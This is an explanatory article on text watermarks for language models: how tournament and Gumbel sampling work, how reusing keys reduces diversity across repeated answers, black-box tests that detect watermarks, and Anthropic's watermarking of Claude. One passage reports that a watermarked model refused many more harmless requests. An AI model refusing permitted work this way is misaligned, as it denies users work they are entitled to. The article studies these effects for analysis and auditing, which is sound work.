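ΔBLEU was 0.12 between unwatermarked runs, 1.90 for permute-reweight, 2.53 for SynthID-Text (Google DeepMind's watermark), and 5.07 for ITS-Edit, the version of inverse sampling that Kuditipudi and colleagues built on a fixed key list. The benchmark therefore confirms that repeated prompts expose a bias, including in watermarks that the 2024 paper did not test. The benchmark did not test the beta-watermark.

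With so few prompts, the size and ranking of the gaps are uncertain. On summaries, for example, permute-reweight had a perplexity gap of 0.16, smaller than the 0.18 between two runs of the unmarked model, which can only be due to chance.

The ITS-Edit result also conflicts with the 2024 appendix, in which a fixed key list almost removed the bias of inverse sampling. One possible explanation is that the benchmark's code started every response at the same place on the list, which would make the responses nearly identical. Lost variety may not fully explain the result, because ITS-Edit also had a lower BLEU score than the unmarked model (18.0 versus 20.2) in a test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts.

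UWBench also weakens the case for permute-reweight over the soft watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found an average of 75.9% of permute-reweight texts and 79.0% of soft-watermark texts with δ at 1, across several models and datasets. The soft watermark also had a smaller ΔBLEU, at 1.14. Permute-reweight still had the smaller perplexity gap on summaries, so the ranking depends on the measure. The advantage Wu and colleagues found may not carry over to other models, languages and context lengths.

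UWBench's closest thing to a test of the beta-watermark is its test of DiPmark, an earlier refinement of permute-reweight by members of the same group. DiPmark had a ΔBLEU of 1.66 and a detection rate of 74.1% at one setting, and a ΔBLEU of 1.23 and a detection rate of 69.3% at a gentler one, which is the same kind of trade-off between bias and detection. MCmark, a newer distortion-free watermark from the group, did better than permute-reweight on both measures, and one version had a ΔBLEU of 0.77 and a detection rate of 95.4%. A provider that weakens a given rule gives up some detection for less bias, but a better rule and detector can get more signal from a similar amount of bias.

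No other research group appears to have published a replication of the repeated-prompt measurements or a test of the beta-watermark. The closest outside evidence comes from *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024), which found that one distortion-free scheme produced more repetitive and lower-quality text than other watermarks, even with repeated-context masking. That experiment measured the quality of the text itself, not how similar the answers to a repeated prompt become.

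## What does key reuse mean for identifying AI-written text?

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024 using SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models in August 2026 using a version of SynthID-Text. In the setting Google chose, the watermark preserves the distribution of one response at a time, so the bias Wu and colleagues described can still appear across several responses.

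### Tournament sampling

The watermark key, which depends on the last few tokens (four in the published experiments), assigns a random 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The server draws two candidates from the model's distribution and keeps the one with the higher number, choosing at random if they tie. This is one layer of a tournament. In the next layer, the server compares the winners using new 0s and 1s from the key, and the last token left goes into the text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers. In the simplest version, the detector recomputes the numbers for each token and averages them, because watermarked text contains more 1s than chance would produce.

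Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the key assigns 0 to A and 1 to the others. A wins a single layer only if both candidates are A, so its probability falls to 0.25, while B rises to 0.45 and C to 0.30. The opposite assignment is equally likely and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, so the two average to the model's probabilities. Every assignment has an equally likely opposite, so the rule is distortion-free for a single token.

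Under any one key, however, the tilt grows with each layer. If two words have probabilities p and 1 − p, a layer that gives them different numbers moves p up or down by p(1 − p). Two answers that reach the same choice with the same key therefore become more likely to agree. For an even choice between two words, the average chance of agreement rises from 50% to at least 90% after 30 layers, compared with 100% under the Gumbel rule. This fits the UWBench results, in which SynthID-Text showed a clear bias when the testers repeated prompts.

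### Preserving one response or several

With repeated-context masking, the provider chooses how many responses, K, the server checks for an earlier use of a context. If K is 1, the server clears its history after every response. If K is 10, it checks the current response and the previous nine. Dathathri and colleagues prove that masking preserves the joint distribution of K responses. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the watermark is weakly distortion-free when K is 1, and would be strongly distortion-free only with an unlimited history.

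Dathathri and colleagues used K = 1 for most of their experiments and acknowledged that preserving the distribution of only single responses brings "some reduction to inter-response diversity". They found that the Gumbel rule also reduced diversity and offered a worse trade-off between diversity and detection. They call the single-response setting "non-distortionary SynthID-Text", the version Google put into Gemini.

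Before the launch, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality. These results are good evidence that individual answers are no worse, but they don't measure the loss of diversity, because someone rating one answer can't tell whether a second answer to the same question would have been nearly the same.

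### The watermark in Claude

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to make their output machine-readable and detectable as artificial. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, note that the law limits this duty according to technical feasibility, cost and the state of the art. Claude models launched since that date have carried text watermarks from the start, and Anthropic applies them worldwide.

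According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, providers had until 2 December 2026 to make older models comply. On 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, including Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

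Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that the watermark has no practical impact on quality or content. It reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests and cites the Gemini ratings. It does not discuss repeated responses.

Anthropic compares the watermark to a board game in which the players read off the digits of pi, from a random starting point, instead of rolling a die. Two such games would almost always start at different digits and so play out differently. This describes the fixed key list of Kuditipudi and colleagues well. But Anthropic also explains that the secret key and a few preceding words determine Claude's choice. If so, two answers that contain the same few words get the same watermark key at that point, unless the company varies its secret keys or masks repeated contexts across answers.

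Outsiders cannot check whether it does. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) lists what an audit of Claude's watermark would have to cover, including its strength, any cutoff that switches it off for predictable text, how the secret keys are managed and how the detector is calibrated. Anthropic has also not disclosed the context length or the masking rules.

### Testing for a watermark without the key

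Stable keys let outsiders test whether a model has a watermark by sending prompts and comparing the answers. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen et al., 2024) presents several such tests. In one, the tester requests the same story many times and counts the distinct versions. If the server uses a fixed list of n keys, q requests should produce about n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^q) versions. With 256 keys and 1,000 requests, this is about 251, whereas an unmarked model would produce close to 1,000.

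Another test is to ask the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a short list. If the watermark key comes from the last few tokens, the watermark biases the choice toward the same words whatever came earlier in the sentence. Gloaguen and colleagues report that their tests easily detected watermarks on five open models, including watermarks that preserve the distribution of a single response.

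Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried ten early versions of the word-choice test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked, and found nothing. Experiments on an open model pointed to a possible reason. If the server includes the prompt in its context history, any context the model copies from the prompt counts as a repeat, and the next word gets no watermark.

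Desyatirikov therefore redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble the context itself. The prompt gave a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits. The model had to write it without spaces after a short phrase such as "I ate", and then choose between plums, limes, dates and kiwis. Desyatirikov planned 50 responses for each combination of ten phrases and nine numbers, and the numbers differed only in the last digit.

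For each number, Desyatirikov averaged how often the model chose its favorite fruit, after removing the differences between phrases. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was 0.57 on Fable 5.1, so changing one digit could change how often the model chose that fruit by 57 percentage points. On two models that Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked, the gaps were 0.07 (Haiku 4.5) and 0.12 (Sonnet 5).

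By November, Anthropic listed both of those models as watermarked, and Desyatirikov repeated the test. Sonnet 5's gap had risen from 0.12 to 0.47. The digits that favored kiwis were largely the same as on Fable 5.1, with a correlation of 0.86, as they would be if the models shared secret keys. Two newer watermarked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, had gaps of 0.48 and 0.39 and a similar pattern.

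The result for Fable 5.1 was nevertheless inconclusive under the plan that Desyatirikov fixed before collecting the data. The model refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered around certain digits. That clustering alone could create a pattern. Sonnet 5 refused no requests in November, but its main test statistic fell in a range that also counted as inconclusive under the plan.

Haiku 4.5 still showed no shift in November, and Anthropic's caveat about sampling settings doesn't explain this, because Desyatirikov used the defaults. Qwen3-8B, an open model running without a watermark, had a gap of 0.59 on the same test, so a large gap doesn't prove that a model is watermarked. The change in Sonnet 5 is stronger evidence, because it appeared on the same prompts after Anthropic added the watermark. It would be misleading only if Anthropic had changed something else about the model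 in those two months.

If the shift comes from the watermark, Anthropic is not using a fresh secret key for each request, because fresh keys would make the tilts cancel out over hundreds of responses. A small pool of keys remains possible, since averaging over M keys shrinks the tilt only by a factor of about √M. Four keys would leave about half of it. It seems unlikely that the server keeps a long history of contexts across all requests and leaves repeated ones unmarked. The test repeated each context hundreds of times, so nearly all of the repeats would have had no watermark.

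### Who is affected

Key reuse matters little to someone who reads a single response. Nemecek and colleagues ran SynthID-Text on two open models and generated one watermarked and one unwatermarked response to each of 500 prompts. Average perplexity changed by 0.3%, which was within the margin of error. On programming problems, the share of correct answers fell by about 3 percentage points on one model and did not measurably change on the other.

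A user who regenerates an answer is more likely to notice the effect of key reuse. With K at 1, the new answer uses the same watermark keys as the old one until the two first differ. The user still gets a different answer, but it tends to start the same way for longer than it would without a watermark. If every word were an even choice between two options, unmarked answers would first differ at the second word on average, and answers with a 30-layer watermark at about the tenth or later.

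In best-of-n selection, a developer generates n answers, scores them with a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) and keeps the best, which helps only if the answers differ. If the scores follow a bell curve and any two have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain over a single answer is √(1 − ρ) times the gain with uncorrelated scores. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, found that the Gumbel rule gave the same output every time for a fixed prompt and seed. They replaced the fixed choice with a random draw, which gave up the exact distortion-free guarantee. Two to four candidates were then enough to largely restore the truthfulness and safety of the unmarked models. On one 8-billion-parameter model, selecting the better of two candidates raised the detector's miss rate on watermarked texts from 2.5% to 3.3%.

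Verma and colleagues also found that the Gumbel rule changed how models behaved in single answers. Phi-3-Mini, for example, refused many more harmless requests. A distortion-free rule should not do this on average over keys. Key reuse might explain the change, though this is conjecture. Chat prompts usually end with the same formatting tokens, so the first word of every answer may share a watermark key. If that key happened to make "Sorry" more likely, it would raise the refusal rate across the whole test.

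The same problem affects people who use a model to generate training data. They often send thousands of similar prompts, so a preference that the key creates after a common phrase will recur throughout the dataset. More data won't average it out unless the keys vary. A model trained on the data can then learn the preference. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *TextSeal* that a model trained on watermarked text inherits a detectable trace of the watermark. This gives providers a reason to keep keys stable, because the trace can reveal that a competitor has trained on their model's output.

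### What providers can do

A provider can keep a pool of secret keys and pick one at random for each answer. With 100 keys, two answers share a key only 1% of the time, but detection needs about twice as much text and 100 times the computation. The average bias across a large dataset falls only to about a tenth of its single-key level.

Masking across responses gives the strongest guarantee, but the unmarked tokens carry no signal. If half of a text is unmarked, the detector needs about four times as much text. The loss is greatest for popular prompts, because later answers reuse phrases from earlier ones. The servers also need a shared record of past contexts. If they clear it from time to time, the same context is sometimes marked and sometimes not, and Gloaguen and colleagues designed a test for this difference.

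TextSeal, which Sander and colleagues developed at Meta, adds true randomness to the Gumbel rule. The provider has two secret keys and, for each token, uses the second with probability α and the first otherwise. Two answers use the same key at a given token with probability θ = (1 − α)² + α². Their excess agreement, meaning how much more often they match than independent draws would, falls to θ times what it would be with a single key. The detector adds the scores under both keys, weighted by 1 − α and α. The watermark's contribution to the total is then multiplied by θ and the random variation by √θ, so detection takes 1/θ times as much text as with a single key.

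The table compares these options for the Gumbel rule, using the calculations above.

| Option | Excess agreement remaining | Text needed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| One secret key | 100% | 1× |
| Pool of 100 keys, one per answer | 1% | about 2× |
| TextSeal, α = 0.1 (the default) | 82% | 1.2× |
| TextSeal, α = 0.5 | 50% | 2× |
| Random 30% of tokens unmarked | 49% | 2× |

Halving the excess agreement doubles the text needed for detection with TextSeal and random skipping, as it does with the beta-watermark. Sander and colleagues likewise found in experiments that TextSeal and a version of skipping performed about equally well. They chose two keys because the method also works with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. A large pool of keys removes far more of the excess agreement for the same amount of text, and its main drawback is the extra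 computation.

Sander and colleagues also report that TextSeal was easier to detect than SynthID-Text at the same level of diversity. They scored SynthID-Text with a simple statistical test because its trained detector does not guarantee a false positive rate. Dathathri and colleagues used the trained detector in their experiments, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

### Making "distortion-free" checkable

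A provider that calls its watermark distortion-free would have to state which guarantee it means. Sander and colleagues use the term for a watermark that preserves single tokens, and they ran their main tests without repeated-context masking. The Gemini setting preserves a whole response. To make the claim about several responses, the provider would also have to disclose K, whether users share one context history, the context length, the watermark's strength and the number of secret keys. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the configuration, such as the strength and any cutoff, reveals nothing about the key.

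How a provider handles keys is harder to verify from outside. A provider could give each customer a separate key, which would reduce collisions between customers but also let the provider trace a text to its source. Anthropic states that its watermark does not identify anyone, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that no external test can confirm this. They call for accredited auditors with access to the key management.

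They also ask providers to release matched outputs with and without the watermark. One pair per prompt would be enough to test quality, but testing diversity would require many responses to each prompt, like the 100 that Wu and colleagues generated. Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate before a system goes on the market, signed detector reports and recalibration afterwards. Article 50 requires neither an independent audit nor a shared test protocol.
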